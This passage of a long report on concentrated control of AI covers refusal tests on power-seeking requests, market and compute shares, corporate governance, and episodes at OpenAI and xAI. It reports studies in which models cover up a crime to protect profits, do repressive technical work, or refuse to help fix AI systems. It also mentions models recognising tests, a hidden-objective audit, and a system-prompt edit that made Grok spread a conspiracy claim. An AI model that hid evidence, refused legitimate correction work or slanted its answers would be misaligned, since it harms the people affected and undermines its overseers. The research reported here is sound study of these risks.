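This result is mixed for anyone hoping that warnings will protect the public. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists, so a successful warning left people more attached to what the researchers considered a misconception. A politician could use the same warning to discredit an honest model. The warning also appealed to people's dislike of the other party, so it might protect people much less when their assistant leans towards the party they support.

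Users may find it hard to tell which way a model leans. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models differ measurably in how they frame answers to everyday political questions. It also found that a model's average position can be misleading, since a model that is liberal overall may be conservative about climate change. An outside inspector would therefore have to check for slant one subject at a time.

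Hackenburg and colleagues describe a more open kind of influence. Even if every campaign can buy the same persuasive AI, its developer can still gain influence by deciding which positions the model will argue for. They also think cheap persuasion might help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

### Whether models refuse to help people take power

Few researchers have tested whether AI would help a person take power, and most of the tests date from 2026. The most systematic test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), sent 576 English requests to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. In a third of the requests, the user wanted to gain power without anyone else losing any. In another third, the user wanted someone else to lose power but would gain none personally. In the rest, the user wanted to take power from someone else.

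This last category includes ordinary ambition as well as power grabs, and none of the requests mentions illegal means. In one, a new PhD wants a post that would let its holder alone set the terms of a national research archive, which the archive's contributors currently decide by vote. The researchers also sent 192 control requests on delicate subjects unrelated to power. The table shows refusal rates for some of the models.

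| Model | Gain power, nobody loses | Someone else loses power | Take power from others | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 5.7 | 46.4 | 53.1 | 35.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 10.4 | 18.2 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 3.1 | 24.5 | 34.9 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 1.6 | 11.5 | 28.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.6 | 6.8 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6 | 12.0 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
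| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Average of all 24 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 23.6 | 20.3 |

Among the three kinds of request about power, all 24 models refused most often when the user wanted to take power from others, and least often when nobody would lose any. The refusal rate for requests to take power rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Control requests showed no such trend, so the models seem to respond to the size of the group that would lose power. But models that refused many requests about power also tended to refuse many control requests, so Grok's high figure may partly reflect a general readiness to refuse.

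The models' odds of refusing a request about power also roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The models were a little more willing to help users take power from Americans than to help American users take it from others. Chinese and American models had the same bias, which is some evidence that models don't simply favour their developer's country.

The right refusal rate is hard to determine. The models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society, but someone campaigning to move a decision from a referendum to a ministry is doing politics, and may be right. The test also counted only the first answer, though a determined user can try again. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check on eight models suggested that reasoning lowers refusal rates.

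Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* used requests that are much harder to defend. In March 2026 Hall, who writes for the newsletter Free Systems, gave five models 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian governments have done, such as building a mass surveillance system. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request with a directly stated purpose, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Euphemistic wording made all five somewhat more compliant. In the hardest scenarios, Hall asked for routine technical work on software whose repressive purpose was obvious from the software itself, and all five models did almost all of this work.

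In Hall's study, other AI models scored the answers. Hall had not yet checked their scores against human judgments, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Grok 4.3 refused more than any other model in PowerBench, while the earlier Grok 4 was among the most compliant in Hall's test. The two tests used different versions of Grok, different requests and different scoring, so neither result is a good guide to what Grok would do in a real attempt to take power.

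Developers can improve these results when they want to. Free Systems reports that Anthropic now uses Hall's scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them than earlier versions. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future, reports later that Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 tasks in a harder version of the technical set, while the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted 1 of 21. Claude's score may be inflated, because a model can learn to recognise the scenarios it trained on without becoming more careful in others. For this reason, Free Systems calls for new scenarios that are kept secret.

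Anyone using AI for political persuasion would also need a model that will comply. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that in August 2025 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. Newer GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on extreme topics such as terrorism, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any request.

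### Obedience to an employer or a developer

The requests in these tests mostly come from strangers, whereas a controller is more like an employer, whose instructions an AI system has reason to follow. *Do LLMs have a conscience*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, gave GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) roles in fictional companies and had them choose between helping a customer and making the company money at the customer's expense. GPT-4o chose the customer 54% of the time, but never did so when a notice from the chief executive told it to recommend the harmful option. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose the customer about three-quarters of the time after the chief executive threatened to shut it down.

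*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether 16 models would suppress evidence of a crime to protect a company's profits. Most did, often stating in their reasoning that they were covering up a crime. Four models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, behaved properly throughout. They may be better behaved, but the scenario resembled one that Anthropic had published, so they may have learned from similar examples in training. They may also have recognised that this was a test.

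None of these experiments had a model's own developer ask it for help in taking power. Hall comes closest, with some requests that would serve an AI company. A version of GPT-5.4 agreed to write guidelines giving less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, though it warned that this might be viewpoint discrimination. Gemini agreed to build a system that would give executives honest answers and ordinary users manipulated ones. But Hall accepts that testing a model's public version can't show what the head of a company could do by changing the model.

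A model refuses because its developer trained it to, and whoever controls the training can change that. High refusal rates therefore give the public some protection against customers, and perhaps against a government that buys the same product as everyone else. Protection against the developer's chief executive depends on whether staff, a board or a regulator would find out about a change to the training and be able to stop it.

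Outside auditors have had partial success at finding such changes. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded with the help of the training data, but the team without access to that data failed.

A model that refused its own developer would bring other dangers. In *Refusals that could become catastrophic*, a one-day project posted on LessWrong, Claude models usually refused to help modify AI systems when the request sounded harmful. If a company needed to correct a dangerous flaw in its AI, the AI it relied on for research might refuse to help. Hall also argues that if models refuse whatever sounds authoritarian, private companies end up deciding which requests from an elected government are acceptable.

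### From the laboratory to society

A 13-point shift on a scale of agreement doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides, because many will have moved only from mild to stronger support, or from strong to mild opposition. But among people who initially opposed a position in Hackenburg's first two experiments, 48% supported it immediately after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. Many of them had probably changed back months later, and an election result depends only on people's views when they vote.

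To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose 100 million people vote in a two-candidate election, and 10 million of them discuss it with an assistant that its developer has slanted toward one candidate. If 1 in 100 of these people switches to that candidate as a result, 100,000 votes move and the gap between the candidates changes by 200,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close election. If a rival assistant with 5 million such users leaned equally far the other way, the net effect would be half as large.

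Competition limits this kind of influence only if the companies' assistants are biased in different directions. The companies' leaders might support different parties but still agree on an issue that affects them all, such as how heavily to tax AI companies. They have so far disagreed publicly about regulation. Anthropic has given money to a group that opposes one funded by investors in OpenAI. If one assistant were dominant, its bias would reach more people, and no opposing bias would offset it.

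Even a large influence on opinion is different from holding power. If a company helped a friendly candidate win, that politician would still face courts, a legislature and another election. The company would also have to keep persuading voters, because the effects fade and voters may change their minds for other reasons, such as losing their jobs. 80,000 Hours doubts that interfering with what people know and believe would be enough for control by itself, and these experiments provide no evidence that it would.

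Persuasion might be more dangerous if aimed at the few people whose cooperation a plotter needs. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because their participants were strangers with almost nothing at stake. A colonel deciding whether to join a coup would be risking his life and, if Singh is right about coups, would care more about what other officers were going to do than about the facts an AI could list in 14 minutes. If robots replaced the colonel and his soldiers, the outcome would depend on whether the robots refused to take part. The published refusal tests cover general-purpose models rather than military systems, which a government could order to be trained differently.

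## How concentrated control of AI is today

The argument for oversight starts with the claim that a few people control the leading AI systems. Most figures people cite for this describe companies, such as their share of sales or of the world's AI chips. These figures matter because a strong rival can restrain the people who control a company. But we can't infer from market share how many people inside a company make its decisions, or how much influence they have over governments, so those need separate measures.

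### Market shares

Three companies receive an estimated 88% of what American businesses spend on using language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a business's own software send requests to a model. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies how much of their AI work used each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of each business and compared the results with published financial figures.

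Menlo has invested in Anthropic, as its report discloses, so it has an interest in Anthropic coming first. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, examined which models its own customers used in September 2025. Across more than 20,000 organisations, OpenAI had 55.3% of use, Google 13.1% and Anthropic 7.3%. These figures measure use, not spending, and Langfuse's customers are not a random sample of businesses. The two counts differ on which company leads, but even in Langfuse's data the same three companies account for about 76% of use.

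Menlo's earlier estimates show how fast the shares have changed. The mid-2025 column comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025).

| Share of business use (%) | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 32 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 50 | 25 | 27 |
| Google | 7 | 20 | 21 |
| The three together | 69 | 77 | 88 |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Menlo's figures for late 2025 give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, plus at most 144 for the firms that share the remaining 12%. The score for 2023 was at least 2,693, mostly because OpenAI alone had half the market. The market was therefore highly concentrated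 in both years, even though OpenAI lost nearly half its share in between.

OpenAI's loss is evidence against the public-function argument for oversight, which applies to services that people cannot replace without serious loss. Many of these businesses evidently could replace their main supplier within two years. Moving away from all three suppliers is harder. Tully and colleagues found that models with openly released weights had only 11% of the business market, down from 19% a year earlier, and that companies bought 76% of their AI tools ready-made, up from 53% in 2024.

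These figures don't cover consumers. OpenAI has around a billion users worldwide, so it may have much more influence on what the public reads than its 27% share of business spending suggests.

### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in the industry, measures this in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

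| Developer | Best estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

No developer was close to having a monopoly on AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's total, and that all five developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI probably had a little under three times as much as SpaceXAI, but the estimates are uncertain enough that Google may have had more than either. The five developers' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, around three times as much as the year before.

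Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the beginning of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. It estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's total, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

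The leading AI developers are less independent than their rivalry suggests, because some rent computing power from others. Google competes with Anthropic and also supplies much of its computing power. SpaceX, which has its own AI division, rents capacity to both companies. A supplier might be able to stop a customer from training a dangerous model by refusing to rent it chips. That would be a real check, but the person deciding whether to use it would also control an AI company, and might have commercial reasons to refuse a harmless customer or keep serving a dangerous one.

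### How far ahead the leaders are

If competitors catch up within weeks, nobody has exclusive access to the strongest AI for long. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

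Epoch counts models, so the lead passed between companies fewer than 17 times. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98. Epoch records these as two fairly short leads, although OpenAI was ahead for all 194 days. Similarly, in 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro and then its GPT-5 led for a combined 119 days. Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

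The gap can also be measured by how long it takes for a comparable model to become available to everyone. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best models whose weights are public with the best models whose weights companies keep private. Since January 2026, the open models had been four months behind on average, up from three months in October 2025.

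Other measures also show several developers close together. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in July that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The top three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were within three points of one another. Moonshot's result was unusually good for a Chinese developer. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead Epoch AI's own index since 2023 was American, and the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The lead has moved between companies but stayed in the United States. This matters to anyone who worries more about governments than about companies, because one government has legal authority over all the leaders.

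Four months is the delay assumed in the earlier example of a growing lead, so the gap may not stay small if progress speeds up sharply.

These comparisons also leave out models that developers have built but not released. If a company used a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models took another four months to match it, the public would be seven months behind. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's measure of Anthropic's progress was higher than the company's published one, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgment much more than would be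 ideal.

The gap between released models is a minimum estimate of the gap between all models, including unreleased ones. A company that wanted exclusive access to a very capable model would have a good reason not to release it, and no public index would then include its score.

### Who can dismiss whom

Even when companies compete closely, one person may run each of them. One test of a leader's power inside a company is who could dismiss that person. The table shows who could do so at five developers and at Nvidia, the chip supplier.

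| Company | Who has the votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Special trust or foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, over 60% | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | None |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk, a majority | The board, but Musk can outvote all other shareholders | None |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about half between them | The board, which Page and Brin can very probably replace | None |
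| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% on general matters | The board | A trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors | The board | A nonprofit foundation |
| Nvidia | Shareholders, one vote per share | The board, which shareholders elect | None |

The figure for Meta comes from *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. Renta also says Page and Brin hold 90% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but that seems to be roughly their share of a special class of stock with ten votes per share. They hold much less of the total vote, though still enough to win almost any shareholder vote.

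Zuckerberg and Musk fit the definition of a controller best. Each is chief executive and has enough votes to remove directors who oppose him. If Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg, he could replace its members at the next shareholders' meeting. By contrast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, needs the support of Page and Brin. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, owns only a few per cent of it, so its other shareholders could elect a board that would dismiss him. That power is a weak check on him, because they have little reason to use it while the company prospers.

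OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Altman has no block of votes like Zuckerberg's. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was hardly an independent check on the company.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. The company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that it would have five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company called Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. All the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9%,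 so the founders could outvote all the outside investors combined.

Dario Amodei shares this power with the other founders who remain at the company, each of whom gets one vote on how to use the special share. If a simple majority decides, Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need two of the other five. The founders also hold nearly equal numbers of ordinary shares, with less than 2% between the largest and smallest holdings. Control is less concentrated than at Meta, where one person holds it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from their own and that selling more shares will not dilute the founders' votes.

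The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It is meant to have five independent trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. A majority of three might therefore, in principle, be able to get Amodei dismissed. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) points out that the trust's control also weakens the board's independence, because the stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

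From a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, outsiders can dismiss Amodei unless his co-founders and staff unite behind him.

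Probably a few dozen people have a formal say in who runs the six companies, not counting Nvidia's ordinary shareholders. Most are founders, directors or trustees, and the public elected none of them. This supports step 1 better than the market shares do. It also fits The Economist's finding that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have a weaker hold on their companies than Henry Ford had on his. Zuckerberg and Musk have a hold closer to Ford's.

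Oversight includes the ability to see a decision and to block or reverse it, which the power to dismiss someone doesn't guarantee. Directors who meet a few times a year may not learn that a chief executive has ordered a change to a model's training. If they find out a year later, they can replace the chief executive, but other models may have inherited the change by then. Even well-informed directors owe most of their duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the public interest, but members of the public generally can't sue to enforce that duty.

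### Staff as a check on executives

Even a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss needs engineers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that the people who build AI may have more power than the executives who employ them. An experienced technologist once told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and the number had since grown but was still small. Researchers may need years of doctoral training, so a company that loses many of them cannot quickly replace them. Companies may pay the best researchers $5 million a year or more.

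Staff at these companies have used their position to oppose military contracts, ask the financial regulator to investigate their employer, and campaign for better whistleblower protection. They work closely enough with the models to notice dangers early, and they can respond faster than a legislature.

The commentary also mentions staff bringing back a dismissed boss by threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's employees did with Altman in 2023. But this is a poor example of a check on executives, because the board had the formal power to remove Altman and the employees reversed its decision. Anthropic's employees could have a similar effect if they joined the founders in overruling the trust. Staff are a check on a chief executive only when they disagree with him, and he influences whom the company hires.

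The commentary suggests that employees have less reason than executives to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences. That is probably true of many employees, but those who receive much of their pay in shares will lose money if they delay a profitable product. Reuters expected the stock market to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so even a small holding would be worth protecting.

The commentary's author concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a model's release. Executives control the budget, and some employees have resigned after finding they could not do enough to change their company's direction. The author expects others, often with similar ideas, to replace them. Some who leave start rivals, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. This spreads power across more companies, although an equally small group may end up in charge of the new company.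 The author would like employees to organise, and suggests they might elect a board member or form a works council, a body of employees that management has to consult. Either would be closer to oversight than a walkout, because it would exist before a crisis and could ask for information.

The shortage of researchers may not last. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Success would make human researchers easier to replace, so a check that depends on their scarcity would be weakest when the models were most capable. If the scaling claim is right, that is also when a check would matter most.

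### Money and political influence

The leading AI companies are large, but small compared with countries. Anthropic's unaudited revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure that Mowshowitz cites. At that rate, it would take in about $67 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of American national income of around $31 trillion. Alphabet's audited revenue for 2025 was a little over $400 billion, or about 1.3% of that income, most of it from advertising.

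Even these percentages overstate the companies' share of the economy. National income counts only the value each business adds, whereas revenue includes money a company pays its suppliers, such as Anthropic's payments for computing power.

The comparison also suggests that AI companies are still far from gaining control through the economy. Employers worldwide spend about $50 trillion a year on human labour. Anthropic's revenue of $67 billion is 0.13% of that, and would have to double between nine and ten times to match it. Governments are also far from being able to fund themselves from AI. If the United States took all of Anthropic's revenue in tax, the money would cover about 1% of federal spending.

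But it takes much less money to influence politics than to replace other taxpayers. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The $20 million it gave to Public First Action in February 2026 is about 0.015% of that, so the company could greatly increase its political spending and still use only a small share of its money.

Money from the AI industry has gone to both sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes candidates who want stricter state rules for AI. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress in the state's 12th district. A group linked to Public First Action supported him. Spending on the Democratic primary reportedly exceeded $29 million.

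Campaign spending is a poor measure of power. Donors like to back candidates who already look likely to win, so a group can have a long list of victories without having caused any of them. Henry Ford was far better known than any AI executive's political group, and he still lost his race for the Senate. A group can also lose an election and still get what it wants, if other politicians see what happened to the candidate it attacked and decide to leave AI alone. That caution is hard to measure because it leads legislators not to introduce bills they otherwise would have.

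Controllers can also influence governments without campaign money. According to the Brookings commentary, AI executives appeared beside President Trump in the first week of his second term. An executive who can telephone a head of state may have more influence than one who spends millions on advertisements, but his calls don't appear in election records.

The clearest example of AI leaders' political success is a change in the rules for dismissing and suing people like them. Many large American companies are legally based in Delaware, so its laws govern their boards. In 2025, Renta writes, Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies' legal homes to other states, and Delaware changed its law to make it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit insiders. This weakened one of the few checks on what the two men do inside their own companies, and neither had to win an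 election or break a law. Texas, where Musk had moved Tesla and SpaceX, now lets companies bar lawsuits by shareholders who own less than a set amount of stock. Renta's organisation campaigns against such changes. Delaware earns a lot from company fees, which gave it its own reason to change the law but also made the threat effective.

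## Documented decisions by individuals in control

Decisions at OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Nvidia show how people who control AI have used their position, who could have stopped them, and who did. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is a weak check if the directors can't enforce a dismissal. The evidence comes from emails, sworn testimony, company statements and press reports, and much of it from people with something to gain.

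### OpenAI's founders on control by one person

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In an email to Musk that November, which OpenAI (2024) published, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of anything that might compromise the safety of humanity.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and therefore a company that could take investors' money. Musk, who gave $38 million in the early years, wanted to run this company and own most of it. On 12 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people. He expected to end up with 25% of the influence, the least he would be comfortable with.

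Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, nearly agreed. But on 20 September 2017, a day after considering a final commitment, they emailed Musk and Altman to object. Although Musk had told them that he didn't want to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep absolute control once AGI was built, whatever he intended then.

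Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create, in the email's words, "an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear and thought it was a reason not to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They didn't claim to know that Musk would abuse his position, so their objection resembles Pettit's objection to the kindly master.

Musk had apparently told the two that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. This is an early version of the worry that staff will lose their power over an executive as AI improves. They also didn't understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked how AGI fitted with his political goals.

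Musk broke off the talks the same day and left OpenAI's board in February 2018. No court, regulator or investor was involved. He failed to get control because he needed the agreement of his colleagues, who nearly gave it but refused. They admitted that they had been afraid to raise their concerns, and that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

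OpenAI selected and published these emails to discredit a lawsuit Musk had brought against it, and blacked out parts of some. The central one is genuine, since Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record. Altman testified in that lawsuit in May 2026 that the founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and that Musk thought he might pass it on to his children (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). As a defendant, Altman had good reason to make Musk look dangerous. He also testified that, in his experience with start-ups, founders rarely give up control of a successful company, which applies to him as well.

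### The board's dismissal of Altman

By 2023 OpenAI had a large for-profit arm, but the nonprofit's board still governed all of OpenAI's activities (OpenAI, 2023). On 17 November the board used that authority to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman quit in protest. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter demanding that both men return, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, openly backed Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

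The crisis ended after five days, with Altman back in his job and a new board in place. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, later said he regretted it.

OpenAI (2023) announced that the new board had set up a committee of two, its chair Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, to oversee a review of what had happened. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which went through more than 30,000 documents. *Sam Altman Is Officially Back on OpenAI Board* (Gidman, 2024), citing the Associated Press, reports that the firm found the old board had acted in good faith but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the company's finances. *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (OODA Loop, 2024) notes that OpenAI published a summary of the findings but kept the report private. Outsiders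 therefore can't tell what the lawyers concluded about any particular statement of Altman's. The directors who decided what to publish had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought him back.

Some of the missing detail came out two and a half years later, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. If her account is right, Altman got around a safety check by misinforming the person responsible for the technology. Her account doesn't contradict WilmerHale's finding, because the directors may not have known about the incident or may have seen it as a matter of honesty.

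Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the directors. Directors who hear about a release only afterward have no chance to withhold consent. The release may not have broken the plan Altman described in 2015, however, because ChatGPT was hardly a danger to humanity.

Neither woman is a neutral witness. Murati now runs a competing company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati's evidence also partly helps Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

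If the board had explained itself to the staff and warned Microsoft, it might have kept enough employees on its side. But its legal power to remove Altman by a vote still wouldn't have let it keep the employees who threatened to follow him, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court could have done what the board failed to do. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. He wanted the judge to remove both men from the leadership, unwind the restructuring and order more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit arm, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

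On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that California allows three years to bring claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company since 2017, when he had one registered himself. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case.

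Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken their duty to the charity. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge expected an appeal to be difficult, because when Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact. On the substance, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had made money for the nonprofit.

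The lawsuit was a poor way to stop a decision, but it revealed a good deal about one by putting hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes into evidence, along with Brockman's diaries. They included texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg about possibly trying to buy OpenAI together. Musk and Zuckerberg are the two chief executives with the firmest control of their own companies, and the purchase would have given them control of a third.

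But this kind of disclosure depends on a wealthy person having a grudge. The public learned a good deal about how OpenAI's leaders treat their board because two former partners fell out. One of them, Musk, owned a competitor that stood to gain from OpenAI's difficulties.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A developer can change how a chatbot answers everyone by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. In 2025, such changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had visible political effects three times. Users soon noticed because Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X.

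In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up there, had made similar claims himself. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had changed the prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

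The July episode began with an authorised change in which xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, dropped the instruction and apologised. It mainly blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

The most useful measurement is a September 2025 New York Times analysis of how different versions of Grok answered 41 political questions. By July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly social questions. This fits the finding that a model's average political position can be misleading. It also suggests that Musk, who had publicly complained about Grok's politics, didn't get exactly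 the chatbot he wanted.

If xAI's account of the May incident is correct, one unnamed employee was a controller for a few hours; otherwise, somebody more senior gave the order. Nobody outside the company could check the account or had any formal power to reverse the change. Publishing the prompts was an improvement because it lets outsiders see some of these decisions. But xAI can stop publishing them at any time, and prompts don't reveal a slant that comes from training.

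Embarrassment ended all three episodes within days because the changes were crude. Users can easily tell something is wrong when a chatbot brings up South Africa in reply to a question about baseball, but not when it gives a slightly slanted answer about taxes.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

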